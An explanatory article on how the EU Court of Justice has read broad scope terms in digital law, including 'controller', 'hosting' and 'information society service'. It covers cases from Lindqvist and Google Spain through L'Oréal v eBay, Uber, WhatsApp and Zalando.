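# How courts have interpreted broad technology definitions in European digital law

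## How EU digital laws define their reach, and who decides what the words mean

In April 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated the online fashion shop Zalando a "very large online platform", which requires it to assess risks, undergo independent audits and pay an annual supervisory fee. Zalando sued and lost at first instance in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Zalando v Commission* (2025). It has appealed on six grounds, one of which is that it is not an online platform at all, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). If the judges agree with that ground, Zalando will no longer have any of those duties, because they apply only to services that fit the definition.

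EU digital laws place duties only on those who fit a defined term, such as "controller", "hosting provider" or "general-purpose AI model". These scope terms determine who or what a law applies to. Legislators choose broad terms because a law has to remain useful as products change. Regulators and judges therefore decide much of what the terms cover, often a decade or more later and for services that nobody had in mind when the law was adopted.

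### The laws and their enforcers

Six laws matter most here. Two are directives, which each member state has to write into national law, and four are regulations, which apply directly across the Union.

| Law | Main scope terms | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Directive (1995; the GDPR replaced it in 2018) | controller, processor, personal data | national data protection authorities |
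| e-Commerce Directive (2000) | information society service | authorities and courts of the provider's home state |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (2016) | controller, processor, personal data | national authorities; the European Data Protection Board settles their disputes |
| Digital Services Act, or DSA (2022) | hosting service, online platform, very large platform or search engine | national Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for the very large services |
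| Digital Markets Act, or DMA (2022) | core platform service, gatekeeper | the Commission |
| AI Act (2024) | AI system, provider, general-purpose AI model | national authorities for most AI systems; the Commission for general-purpose models |

The two data protection laws govern what organisations may do with information about people. The European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000) lets an online service operate across the Union under the rules of its home country. Until February 2024 it also contained the rules on when an intermediary is liable for its users' illegal content, which are now in the DSA. The DMA concerns the market power of a few very large firms. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, the Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three numerical thresholds, and the company has to prove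 otherwise. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and has separate categories for general-purpose models and for those that pose systemic risk.

Enforcement is more scattered than the table suggests. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment takes the lead, and for many American technology groups that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that it is still an open question whether private individuals can also sue over breaches of the DSA.

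Schrepel (2026), in *Where EU digital law stops*, extracted 273 scope rules from 34 EU digital laws. None of the five laws from 2000 to 2015 reached firms without an establishment in the Union, but 20 of the 34 now do. The DSA applies when the users are in the Union. The AI Act reaches furthest. It can apply to a Californian company that sells résumé-screening software to a Texan employer if that employer uses the scores to fill a post in Paris.

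### Controller, information society service, host, platform

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines a controller as any person, company, public authority or other body which, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" (both why and how) of processing personal data. The definition applies regardless of size, sector or whether the body seeks profit. Its terms are also broad, since personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, and processing covers operations from collection to erasure.

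The definition of a controller does not specify how much influence counts as "determining", so courts have had to decide this in cases on shared responsibility. A company that handles data purely on someone else's behalf is a processor and has lighter duties. Individuals are exempt when they handle data for a "purely personal or household activity".

"Information society service" is an older and odder phrase, which the e-Commerce Directive took from a 1998 law on technical standards. Recital 17 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs in front of a law's articles) gives its elements in the text that the European Union adopted in 2000. Someone must normally provide the service

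1. for remuneration,
2. at a distance,
3. by electronic equipment that processes and stores data, and
4. at the individual request of the person who receives it.

Recital 18 gives examples. Selling goods online qualifies, but delivering them does not. Video on demand qualifies, while television does not meet the fourth element because a broadcaster transmits whether or not any viewer asks. Medical advice that requires a physical examination does not qualify because it cannot be given at a distance. The payment need not come from the user, so a free search tool can qualify as long as running it is an economic activity.

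The DSA's categories fall within this one. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2022), an intermediary service is an information society service that does one of three things: merely transmits users' information ("mere conduit"), stores it briefly to speed up transmission ("caching"), or provides hosting. Hosting means the "storage of information provided by, and at the request of, a recipient". *Who does the DSA apply to?*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, gives examples that include cloud providers, online marketplaces and social media. Whether a service counts as hosting depends mostly on the words "provided by". A shop that writes all its own product pages is not hosting, because it stores only its own information.

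An online platform is a host that also disseminates users' information to the public, a potentially unlimited number of third parties, at their request. A private file storage service is therefore a host but not a platform. A service that disseminates information to the public is exempt only if the public part is a minor and purely ancillary feature (or a minor functionality) of something else, cannot be used without that other service for objective and technical reasons, and has not been combined with it to avoid the Act. The standard example is a comments section under newspaper articles. A platform with more than 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU can be designated as very large.

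A host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content, or removes it promptly after finding out. Under the e-Commerce Directive, this protection was the main effect of being classed as a host, so companies argued that they were hosts. The DSA kept the protection but added a long list of duties for hosts, so companies now have reasons to argue that they are not. The definition that judges shaped in the earlier disputes also applies in the newer ones.

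### How a definition reaches a court

Regulators usually interpret a definition before the courts do, and they often publish guidelines before deciding any cases. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has published guidelines on the term "controller", and the Commission has done the same for general-purpose AI models. Guidelines do not bind courts, but they show companies how an authority intends to act, and an authority that departs from its own guidelines without good reason risks being challenged in court.

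A regulator's formal decision does bind the company, but the company can challenge it, and challenges take years. The newspaper Business Recorder reported in February 2026 that the Irish authority had imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines on large technology companies since 2020 but had collected €17.5 million, because litigation held up all but two of its completed investigations. An industry can therefore follow a regulator's view of a scope term for a long time before any court has tested it.

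Challenges to a national authority's decision and disputes between private parties start in national courts. When the outcome depends on what EU law means, the national court can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, for a preliminary ruling. A national court of last instance must ask, unless the Court of Justice has already dealt with the point or the answer is obvious. The Court of Justice interprets the law and the national court applies it to the facts, though the ruling is sometimes so specific that it leaves the national court little to decide. The referring court must follow the ruling even if a higher court in its own country, including the constitutional court, has ruled otherwise.

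Under this procedure, the national judge, not the parties, decides when to refer a question and how to word it, and the question must matter to the actual dispute. Both rules affect how scope terms develop, and the second means that even a question important to a whole industry may have to wait for a case with the right facts. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) proposed in November that the Court refuse two questions from a Budapest court about training language models on news articles, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. An Advocate General is an independent member of the Court who proposes a non-binding solution before the judges decide.

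A company can challenge an EU body's decision, such as Zalando's designation, directly in the EU courts in Luxembourg. It has two months to bring an annulment action, a lawsuit asking the courts to strike the decision down. The General Court hears the case first and examines both facts and law. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision, so a designated company must meet its obligations while the case continues.

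### WhatsApp v European Data Protection Board

Some decisions are partly national and partly European, and it used to be unclear where a company should challenge them. The Court of Justice answered that question on 10 February 2026, sitting as a Grand Chamber, the large formation it reserves for important cases.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) sets out the history of the case. In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp told people enough about its use of their data. Two years later it sent a draft decision to the other national authorities. They could not agree on it, so the Irish authority referred the dispute to the Board. In July 2021 the Board adopted a binding decision in which it found infringements and told the Irish authority to increase the fines. It also classified "lossy hashed" data (codes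 computed from phone numbers in a way that discards part of the number) as personal data. That is purely a question of scope, because the GDPR applies only to personal data. The Irish authority issued its final decision that August, with fines totalling €225 million.

WhatsApp challenged the Irish decision in an Irish court and the Board's decision in the General Court. The General Court refused to hear the case because it regarded the Board's decision as an intermediate step. In effect, WhatsApp had to raise all its objections in the Irish court.

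On appeal, the Court of Justice held that the General Court had treated two separate questions as one. Its reasoning appears in the Court's monthly digest for February 2026. Whether an act can be challenged depends on the act, not on who is suing. The act must come from an EU body and be intended to have legal effects on a third party, who need not be the applicant. The Board's decision bound the Irish authority and every other authority concerned, and it set out the Board's final position. It was not preparatory, even though another decision followed.

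A company that is not the addressee of an act may sue only if the act concerns it both individually and directly. The General Court had already accepted that WhatsApp was individually concerned. Direct concern means that the act itself changes the company's legal position and leaves no discretion to those who carry it out. WhatsApp met both conditions for direct concern, because the Board's findings required it to change its contracts with users and the Irish authority could not depart from those findings. The Irish authority set the exact amount of the fine and decided some points that had never gone to the Board, but the Court gave this little weight.

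The case went back to the General Court, which has to rule on the merits. Meanwhile, an Irish judge whose case depends on the Board's decision should normally wait for the EU courts to rule, or ask the Court of Justice whether the decision is valid. The Court of Justice's ruling means that when an EU body's reading of a scope term binds a national regulator, the affected company can challenge that reading directly in the EU courts. Under the same test, companies cannot challenge non-binding guidelines, because these have no legal effects. A company that objects to the Board's guidance on "controller" therefore still has to wait for an authority to apply it.

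### How the Court reads a word

A term in an EU law has one meaning throughout the Union, called an autonomous meaning, unless the law refers to national law for it. A German court therefore may not use German legal concepts to define "hosting" or "payment". All the official language versions are equally authentic, so a party cannot win simply by citing the most favourable translation.

The Court considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and related laws, and the law's purpose. Reading a word in light of that purpose is called purposive interpretation. Where two readings are possible, the Court tends to prefer the one that makes the provision effective, a principle known as *effet utile* (practical effectiveness). These methods are also standard well beyond the courts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*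 (2026) applies them, under the headings literal, systematic and teleological, to a single commitment in a voluntary code for AI model providers.

In the WhatsApp judgment, the Court had to decide what counts as "publication" of a decision. The Board argued that WhatsApp had sued too late. The two-month time limit runs from a decision's publication or notification or, failing both, from the day the company learned of it. The Board had never notified WhatsApp of the decision, but it had put it on its website. The Court read "publication" broadly, to include not only the EU's Official Journal but also a website where EU legislation provides for publication there. On that basis, WhatsApp had sued in time.

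By contrast, the Court reads exceptions strictly. This matters because exclusions are the largest class in Schrepel's count, at 72 of the 273 rules. Together, broad definitions and narrow exceptions bring most disputed cases within the law. However, a law's purpose cannot override clear wording, and companies can plead legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them. Zalando made this argument, but the General Court rejected it.

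The methods usually agree, but they give different answers in a pending case about the word "free". In February 2015 Facebook told users on its registration page that the service "is and remains free". A German consumer federation sued, relying on an EU rule against describing a product as free when consumers have to pay for it. The German courts dismissed the claim because users hand over data but bear no financial cost. This is quite a natural reading of the words, since most people who say they paid for something mean money.

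Advocate General Laila Medina reached the opposite conclusion on 19 November 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). From the text, she argues only that "pay" does not have to mean money. She relies more on context. Other EU consumer laws already recognise contracts in which people obtain digital services in return for data, so she considers it inconsistent to treat data as consideration under those laws but the service as free under this one. She also argues from the law's purpose that a rule limited to money would protect people least where they are least aware of what they give up. She would exempt data that the company processes only to provide the service or to meet legal obligations.

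She acknowledges a weakness in the argument from context, which is that some of those other laws date from after 2015 and cannot change what the rule meant then. One could also object that courts should stay close to the wording of this rule because it belongs to a list of practices banned in all circumstances, without case-by-case assessment. The legislature dealt with a similar problem in the e-Commerce Directive by stating in a recital that "remuneration" can come from someone other than the user. The rule on "free" has no such sentence, and the judges have not yet ruled.

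## 2003 to 2014: search engines, marketplaces and social networks under older laws

The Data Protection Directive dates from 1995, when the first search engines were just appearing, and the e-Commerce Directive from 2000, before social networks had a mass audience. Between 2003 and 2014, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) applied these two laws to a parish website, keyword advertising, an online marketplace, a social network, a newspaper's website and a search engine. In the two data protection cases, those covered by the terms that set the law's scope had duties under it, while in the other four, companies wanted the exemptions for hosts and other intermediaries.

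### Lindqvist: a parish web page

Bodil Lindqvist helped to prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998 she made some web pages on her home computer for parishioners preparing for confirmation. According to *EU court of justices rules against personal data on website* (2003), a report by the digital rights group EDRi, she also posted details about herself and 18 colleagues, which she intended as humour. She mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. She took the pages down when she heard that some colleagues objected. Prosecutors still charged her with processing personal data without notifying the Swedish authority, and with handling health data and sending data abroad without permission. A court fined her, and she appealed.

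The appeal court asked whether the directive covered pages like these, and in *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003) the CJEU held that it did. A person's name together with a phone number, or with information about her working conditions or hobbies, is personal data. Putting it on a web page means loading it onto a server, which is at least partly automatic and therefore counts as "processing".

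Lindqvist had better arguments under the directive's exceptions. One excluded activities outside the scope of Community law, and she had no commercial aim. The Court confined this exception to activities of the state, such as defence and criminal law, because otherwise judges would have to decide case by case whether an activity affected trade between member states. The other exception, for purely personal or household activities, covered private and family life, such as correspondence or an address book. It did not apply to Lindqvist because she had published the data to an indefinite number of people.

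The Court read one term, "transfer", narrowly. The directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries outside the Union, and anyone in the world with an internet connection could open Lindqvist's pages. The Court held that she had not made such a transfer by loading the data onto a page stored with a hosting provider in the Union. Given the state of the internet when the directive was drafted, the Court saw no reason to presume that the legislature meant to cover such uploads. If they counted as transfers, every upload would be a transfer to every country with internet access, and member states would have to keep all personal data off the internet if even one of those countries had inadequate protection.

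The Court left the Swedish judges to balance the colleagues' privacy against Lindqvist's freedom of expression, and to make sure that any penalty was proportionate.

### Google France: where the neutrality test came from

Google's AdWords service let advertisers reserve keywords. When a user's search matched a keyword, Google displayed the advertiser's link and a short message under the heading "sponsored links", and the advertiser paid for each click. The CJEU's *Google France & Google* (2010) arose from three French cases about this service. In one, Louis Vuitton discovered in early 2003 that searches for its trade marks brought up links to sites selling imitations. Google also let advertisers combine those trade marks with words such as "imitation" and "copy". Vuitton sued in Paris and won in 2005, then again on appeal in 2006. French courts also held Google liable in the other two cases,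 which concerned advertisements for competitors of a travel business and a matrimonial agency. Google took all three to France's Cour de cassation, which referred them to the CJEU in 2008.

Google won on trade mark law because the Court held that a company that sells keywords allows its clients to use a trade mark but does not use it in its own commercial communication. Google could still be liable under national law for its part in the advertisers' infringements, and it relied on the hosting exemption as its defence. The French judges therefore asked whether the AdWords service consisted of storing information provided by its users.

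In September 2009, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro had concluded that the hosting exemption did not cover AdWords. Lilian Edwards, professor of internet law at the University of Sheffield, explained and criticised his reasoning in *Stuck in ‘Neutral’?* (2009), an article for the Society for Computers and Law based on research commissioned by Google UK. Maduro accepted that AdWords was an information society service and that it stored advertisers' text, so it "nominally" met the definition of hosting. But he thought the exemption existed to keep the internet a free and open space. He inferred from the ban on general monitoring obligations, in Article 15 of the directive, that a provider had to stay neutral towards the information it carried. In his view, Google's ordinary search results were neutral because Google had no financial interest in bringing any specific site to the user's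 attention, but AdWords was not because Google earned money from the advertisements it displayed.

The Court kept the idea of neutrality but gave it a different legal basis. It held that AdWords had every element of an information society service, although Vuitton and the other claimants had argued otherwise. It then held that Google stored information for advertisers, since it kept their keywords, links and messages in its servers' memory. But because the exemption appears in a part of the directive entitled "liability of intermediary service providers", the Court also required Google to have acted as an intermediary. It defined that role using recital 42, which limits the exemptions to activity "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature", implying that the provider has neither knowledge of the information nor control over it.

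The quotation left out half of recital 42. The recital describes the technical process of operating a communication network over which information "is transmitted or temporarily stored", for the sole purpose of making transmission more efficient. That description fits an internet access provider or a company that makes temporary copies, but not a host, which stores information for as long as its customer wants.

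The Court held that Google did not lose the exemption merely because it charged for the service, set the payment terms and gave clients general information. Nor did a match between a keyword and a search term prove that Google knew what advertisers had entered. Google's role in writing the message that accompanied the link, or in establishing or selecting keywords, was relevant, and the Court left the French judges to decide whether that role had been active enough to give Google knowledge of the data or control over them. Google had automated the process, and advertisers picked their own keywords and wrote their own messages, but Google supplied the keyword options that included "imitation" and "copy".

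The judgment was better for Google than Maduro's position, which would have denied AdWords the exemption altogether. The journal article *Technical, automatic and passive* suggested that the judgment might matter even more for sites built on users' contributions, because it gave them a way to qualify for the exemption. In December 2013, according to LexBlog, the Paris Court of Appeal held that Google was a mere host in a different case, which a French actor had brought over a press article and photographs.

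### L'Oréal v eBay: optimising, promoting and the diligent operator

L'Oréal sells its cosmetics through a closed network of authorised distributors. In May 2007 it wrote to eBay to complain about widespread infringements on eBay's European sites, and it then sued in several countries, including England. The English case concerned 17 items that individuals had sold on eBay's British site. Two were counterfeits. L'Oréal objected to the other 15 because they were either testers and samples not intended for sale or goods meant for the North American market. Some were also sold without their packaging.

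The CJEU's *L’Oréal and Others* (2011) records the High Court in London's findings on eBay's role. eBay took a percentage of each sale. It sometimes helped sellers improve their listings, set up online shops and increase their sales, and it bought L'Oréal's trade marks as Google keywords to advertise products on its site. It also used filters, suspended sellers who broke the rules, and ran a notice and take-down programme that L'Oréal had declined to join. The High Court thought eBay could do more, but said this did not mean the law required it to. It asked the CJEU whether an online marketplace was a host, and when a marketplace became "aware" of illegal listings.

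In an opinion that the CJEU (2010) published in December, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen argued against the neutrality test that the Court had adopted nine months earlier. He argued that recital 42 concerns only transmission and temporary copies, and that recital 46 is the relevant one for hosts because it refers expressly to the storage of information and does not require passivity. He wrote that it would be "surreal" for eBay to lose its protection because it guided the contents of listings by technical means. In his view, eBay was exempt as a host as long as users uploaded their listings without prior inspection or control involving contact between its staff and the user.

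He also argued that the exemptions protect activities, not types of company, because few firms do only one thing and any definition of the ideal hosting business would soon be out of date. eBay could therefore be exempt for storing sellers' listings but liable for the advertisements it bought on Google, where it was itself the advertiser.

The Court kept the test in July 2011. It accepted that eBay stored information from its sellers, but again held that storage alone did not qualify a provider for the exemption. The exemption does not cover a provider whose "active role" allows it to know or control the data. A provider does not take an active role merely by storing offers, setting terms, taking payment and providing general information, but it does if it helps a seller by "optimising the presentation of the offers for sale in question or promoting those offers". The Court did not answer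 Jääskinen's argument about recital 42. It cited its earlier judgment for the test, without the recital, and described the exempt activity as "technical and automatic", leaving out the word "passive".

A marketplace without an active role could still be liable. In a claim for damages, a host loses the exemption if it knew of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have recognised that an offer was illegal, and then failed to act quickly. It does not matter whether the host learned of the facts through its own investigation, from a notice or in some other way, although a notice can be too vague or poorly supported to count. This standard is stricter for companies than the one Jääskinen had proposed for "actual knowledge", which excluded anything a host merely ought to have known.

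The Court also held that national judges must be able to order a marketplace to help end existing infringements and prevent further ones, but may not order it to monitor all the data of all its customers. The High Court in London still had to decide whether eBay had optimised or promoted the 17 offers and, if it had not, whether it had been aware of their illegality.

### Objections to the neutrality test

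Almost every commercial site sorts, formats and recommends what its users send, and sells advertising. In her SCL article, Edwards asked how much of this a host could do before it stopped being neutral. She asked about advertisements on a newspaper's site and on a local community website that earned a little money from them. She thought that Maduro's contrast between natural and paid results did not hold in practice, because Google also manipulates its natural results. For example, it had penalised BMW for conspicuous attempts to game the rankings. If a company that intervenes in this way is not neutral, search engines could lose protection for keeping their results usable.

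Edwards also thought the test unnecessary. The directive already withdrew protection from a host that was aware of facts that made illegality apparent, and from one whose users acted under its authority or control. Judges could use those two rules against a complicit platform.

In its 2010 and 2011 judgments, the Court partly addressed these concerns. It held that a provider does not lose the exemption merely because it is paid, and so rejected the financial version of neutrality that troubled Edwards. It also considered awareness, as she had suggested, but added the diligent operator standard to the neutrality test rather than replacing that test. A marketplace that promotes some offers loses protection only "in the case of those data" and remains a host for its other listings, which is close to Jääskinen's point about activities.

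This last limit matters less if a site optimises every listing. *L'Oreal v eBay*, a note on the judgment by the law firm CMS, called the passage on active assistance probably the most concerning part for marketplaces and raised the question of whether giving users templates or formatting tools would count. The Court did not answer this, but its examples concern help with particular offers, which suggests that they do not cover a standard form for all sellers. An automatic ranking system is harder to classify because it applies to everyone but promotes particular offers. The Court did not deal with ranking and recommendation directly until *YouTube and Cyando* in 2021.

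Jääskinen's more generous definition of hosting could also come with a heavier duty once a host had received a notice. He would have treated the host as knowing about a new listing if the same seller repeated an already reported infringement of the same trade mark. Mark Owen, a lawyer at Harbottle & Lewis, objected in SCL's *L'Oréal v eBay* (2010) that sites would then have to prevent the same infringement from recurring or risk being sued, which some could not afford. Until then, he wrote, most people had thought that rights owners had to keep watching and complaining.

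### SABAM v Netlog and Papasavvas

The next hosting case concerned a social network, and the Court barely discussed whether it was a host. SABAM, which collects royalties for Belgian authors, composers and publishers, complained that users of Netlog were posting its members' music and films on their profile pages without permission. It asked a Brussels court to order Netlog to stop this, with a penalty for each day of delay. Netlog objected that such an order would amount to a general duty to monitor. The Brussels court asked the Court whether it could order a host to install a filter, entirely at the host's expense and for an unlimited time, that would check almost everything stored by any of its users.

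In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the CJEU ruled that a national court could not order the social network Netlog to install a general filter against copyright infringement. Netlog would have had to examine nearly all the information of all its users, which is the general monitoring that Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive prohibits. The filter would also have been a costly and permanent burden on Netlog's business. It would have involved analysing users' personal data, and it might have blocked lawful posts, since software may fail to distinguish legal from illegal uses of a work. The ruling left the Brussels court little to decide about this order, although it could still consider a narrower one. The CJEU had ruled similarly on internet access providers in November 2011. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *SABAM v Netlog* (2012) explained that scanning files on one's own servers is technically very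 different from filtering traffic on a network, but Article 15 covers both.

The Court classified Netlog as a host because it stored the information users supplied for their profiles. Nobody disputed this classification, and the Court did not ask whether Netlog arranged or promoted profiles in ways that gave it an active role. Although *SABAM v Netlog* is good authority on filtering, it is therefore weak authority on whether a social network passes the neutrality test.

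*Papasavvas* began when Sotiris Papasavvas sued a Cypriot daily newspaper for defamation over its own articles, which had also appeared on its website. *Papasavvas, civil liability for internet publishing, the CJEU clarifies the law* (Woods, 2014) reports that the Cypriot court asked whether any of three kinds of site was a mere conduit, a caching service or a host. The first was a free site with the printed newspaper in electronic form, the second was a free online newspaper funded by advertising, with articles by its own staff and freelancers, and the third was either of these behind a subscription.

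The definition of an information society service refers to remuneration. WILMap's *Sotiris Papasavvas v O Fileleftheros Dimosia Etaireia Ltd and Others*, an entry in Stanford's database of intermediary liability law, explains that the Court of Justice held that a free newspaper site met this definition through income from advertisements. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the Court reasoned that a newspaper company that posts its own newspaper in principle knows and controls what it posts, so it is not an intermediary and cannot use the liability exemptions, whether or not readers pay. The Cypriot court therefore had to decide the claim under ordinary defamation law. The words "in principle" leave some room for unusual facts, and the judgment does not apply to readers' comments, which the publisher does not write.

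### Google Spain: a search engine as controller

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD. A Google search for his name produced links to two 1998 pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that announced an auction of property to recover his social security debts. He wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages and Google to stop showing them. The AEPD rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had published the notices lawfully on a ministry's order, but upheld the one against Google. Google sued, and the Audiencia Nacional, a high court in Madrid, asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether a search engine processes the personal data on other people's pages and, if so, whether its operator is the controller.

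Jääskinen (2013), again the Advocate General, warned in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* against applying the 1995 definitions literally to technology that the legislature had not foreseen. He accepted that a search engine processes personal data, but not that it "determines the purposes and means" of doing so.

- The controller's duties presuppose someone who is aware of handling a defined category of personal data and intends to handle them as personal data. A search engine's software goes through text without distinguishing names from anything else, and its operator knows only as a statistical matter that some pages contain personal data.
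- The operator cannot change or delete anything on the publisher's page, so it cannot carry out most of a controller's duties there.
- The directive prohibited the processing of sensitive data, such as health data, except on limited grounds. If the operator were a controller, a search engine would be unlawful whenever it indexed a page that contained such data without one of those grounds.
- The e-Commerce Directive's exemptions rest on the principle that an automated, technical and passive relationship to content creates neither control nor liability.

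He accepted that an operator would become a controller in some cases, for example if it ignored the codes that publishers use to ask search engines not to index a page.

His last reason came from the same body of law as the neutrality test he had criticised in the eBay case. He wanted the Court to use one notion of control for both directives. If the Court had agreed, a company that handled content automatically would usually have been outside data protection law and protected from liability.

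In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU started from the wording of the Data Protection Directive, which defines processing to include operations such as collecting, recording, organising, storing and disclosing data. A search engine operator "collects" data when it explores the web automatically and systematically, and it then records, organises and stores the data and makes them available in its results. These operations count as processing even if the operator does not distinguish personal data from other information. The Court also relied on *Lindqvist*, which held that loading personal data onto a web page is processing.

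The Court then turned to "controller". It reasoned that the operator decides why and how the search engine runs, and therefore determines the purposes and means of the processing that it carries out itself. The Court added that the legislature had defined "controller" broadly to ensure "effective and complete protection" of the people concerned. Excluding an operator because it has no control over other people's pages would, it said, contradict both the wording and that purpose.

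The judges supported this by describing the harm. Someone who searches for a name gets a structured overview of what the internet contains about that person, and can build a more or less detailed profile from it. Without the search engine, a user might never have found the separate pages or connected them. The operator's activity therefore affects people in addition to what the publishers do, and the operator remains responsible even though publishers can opt out of indexing. At most, the publishers and the operator might determine the means of processing together, a possibility that became important in *Fashion ID* and the other cases on joint controllers.

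The Court did not directly answer the objection about sensitive data. It held that the operator must comply "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase that SCL's *Google Spain* also highlights. This suggests that a search engine does not have to check every page before indexing it, but the phrase is not in the directive, and the Court did not explain which duties it limits. Two weeks after the judgment, a written answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2014) summarised the reasoning as being that an operator "collects" data and is therefore a controller. That omits a step, since collecting data only makes the activity processing. The operator is the controller because it decides the purposes and means of that processing.

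The judges read the directive's territorial rule broadly as well. Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States, and its Spanish subsidiary sold advertising. The Court held that the processing took place "in the context of the activities" of the subsidiary, because the advertising made the search engine profitable. It also ruled that people can require the operator to remove links from the results of a search for their name, even when the publication is lawful. As a rule, their rights outweigh the operator's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page that way, unless, for example, they play a role in public life. The Madrid court had to check whether such an exception applied, but the Court indicated that Costeja González probably had the right to removal, since the matter was sensitive and the notices were 16 years old.

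### Two meanings of control

These judgments only partly fit a pattern in which the Court read "control" broadly where control brought duties, and attached conditions to the exemption from liability.

| Judgment | Term | Effect of coming within it | How the Court read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lindqvist* | processing of personal data | duties | broadly |
| *Lindqvist* | household activity | no duties | narrowly |
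| *Lindqvist* | transfer to a non-EU country | duties | narrowly |
| *Google France*, *L'Oréal v eBay* | hosting | protection from liability | only without an active role |
| *SABAM v Netlog* | hosting | protection from liability | accepted, as nobody disputed it |
| *Papasavvas* | information society service | access to the directive's benefits | broadly |
| *Papasavvas* | intermediary exemptions | protection from liability | refused to a publisher |
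| *Google Spain* | controller | duties | broadly |

The clearest exception is "transfer" in *Lindqvist*. The Court declined a broad reading, which would have brought more duties, because the result would have been unworkable. In *Google Spain*, Jääskinen made the same kind of argument about sensitive data, but the Court did not accept it. The difference may be that the rest of the directive already applied to Mrs Lindqvist's pages, so the Court could protect people without the rules on transfers. In *Google Spain*, an operator that was not a controller would have had none of the directive's duties for its search results.

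*SABAM v Netlog* is a different kind of exception. The Court let Netlog keep its protection without examining its role, and SABAM, the complainant, lost. In most of the other judgments, the Court's reading favoured the complainant or at least allowed the claim to continue. The filter SABAM sought would have affected every Netlog user, so fundamental rights weighed against SABAM as well as for it.

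"Information society service" does not follow the pattern either. Companies wanted the term to cover them so that they could invoke the law, and the Court read it generously in both *Google France* and *Papasavvas*. The conditions came later, when the Court considered the exemption from liability. The rule that courts read exceptions strictly might explain those conditions, but the CJEU's Advocate General in the eBay case disputed that the exemptions were exceptions. He regarded them largely as a restatement of existing law, because in many member states a host that was not at fault would not have been liable anyway.

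The word "control" also refers to different things in the two groups of cases. In the hosting cases it means control over the particular advertisement or listing, while in the data protection cases it means deciding on the operation, whatever content passes through it. In *Google France* the Court accepted that Google displayed advertisements under conditions that it controlled, and ranked them partly by what advertisers paid, yet it did not treat this as control over the advertisers' data. In *Google Spain*, deciding how the search engine worked was enough to make Google the controller, although it had written none of the pages.

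A company could therefore be passive enough for the hosting exemption and still be a controller of the same data. In this period the Court did not have to decide which status prevailed when a user's post breached data protection law. The e-Commerce Directive excluded questions covered by the Data Protection Directive, but judges and lawyers disagreed about how far that exclusion went. The Court did not address the problem until *Russmedia* in 2025.

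## 2017 to 2020: whether an app is a digital service, a taxi firm or a telephone company

In the earlier cases, companies mostly wanted to be classed as information society services because they needed that status to qualify for the exemptions from liability. Uber, Airbnb and a Romanian taxi app wanted it because the status itself limits how far a member state can regulate a business.

Under the e-Commerce Directive, a member state may not restrict an information society service provided from another member state, except on grounds such as public security, public health or consumer protection. An exception must target a particular service and be proportionate, and the state must first ask the provider's home country to act and tell the Commission what it intends to do. The directive also bars states from requiring prior authorisation just for offering such a service. A separate directive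 on technical standards requires states to send the Commission any draft rules aimed at these services, and they cannot enforce rules against anyone if they failed to send them.

A transport firm gets none of this, and even the EU's general Services Directive, which restricts licensing schemes, does not apply to transport, so a city can demand a taxi licence. A telecoms company is subject to its own EU rules, which mostly add duties. It may have to notify national regulators. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, EU telecoms law has no one-stop shop, so the authorities of every member state where the company's customers live can regulate it.

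### Uber and the "overall service"

In October 2014 Elite Taxi, an association of professional taxi drivers in Barcelona, sued Uber's Spanish company for unfair competition. Uber's drivers were non-professionals using their own cars, and neither they nor Uber had the licences that Barcelona's taxi rules require. The CJEU's *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017) records that the Barcelona judge thought the outcome depended on how Uber's service was classified. If it fell under the rules on information society services or under the Services Directive, Uber's practices could not be unfair. Elite Taxi, which went on to win, argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because classification was a matter of fact. The Court replied that the Spanish judge had already established the facts, and that deciding which EU category they fit was a matter of interpreting EU law.

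The Court first accepted two points that supported Uber's case. Connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving the passenger, and a paid service that makes this connection through a smartphone app in principle meets every element of the definition of an information society service.

But the Court held that Uber did more than connect people. It selected non-professional drivers and gave them an app without which they would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them. It also had "decisive influence" over the conditions under which they drove. The Court mentioned three facts in support of this:

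- Uber set at least the maximum fare.
- It collected the fare from the passenger and then paid part of it to the driver.
- It had some control over the quality of the cars and over the drivers and their conduct, and could in some cases exclude a driver.

The Court concluded that the app was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport, so it classified Uber's service as a transport service. It cited earlier rulings that transport includes any service "inherently linked" to physically moving people or goods. The EU had no common rules on this kind of urban transport, so member states could regulate it themselves.

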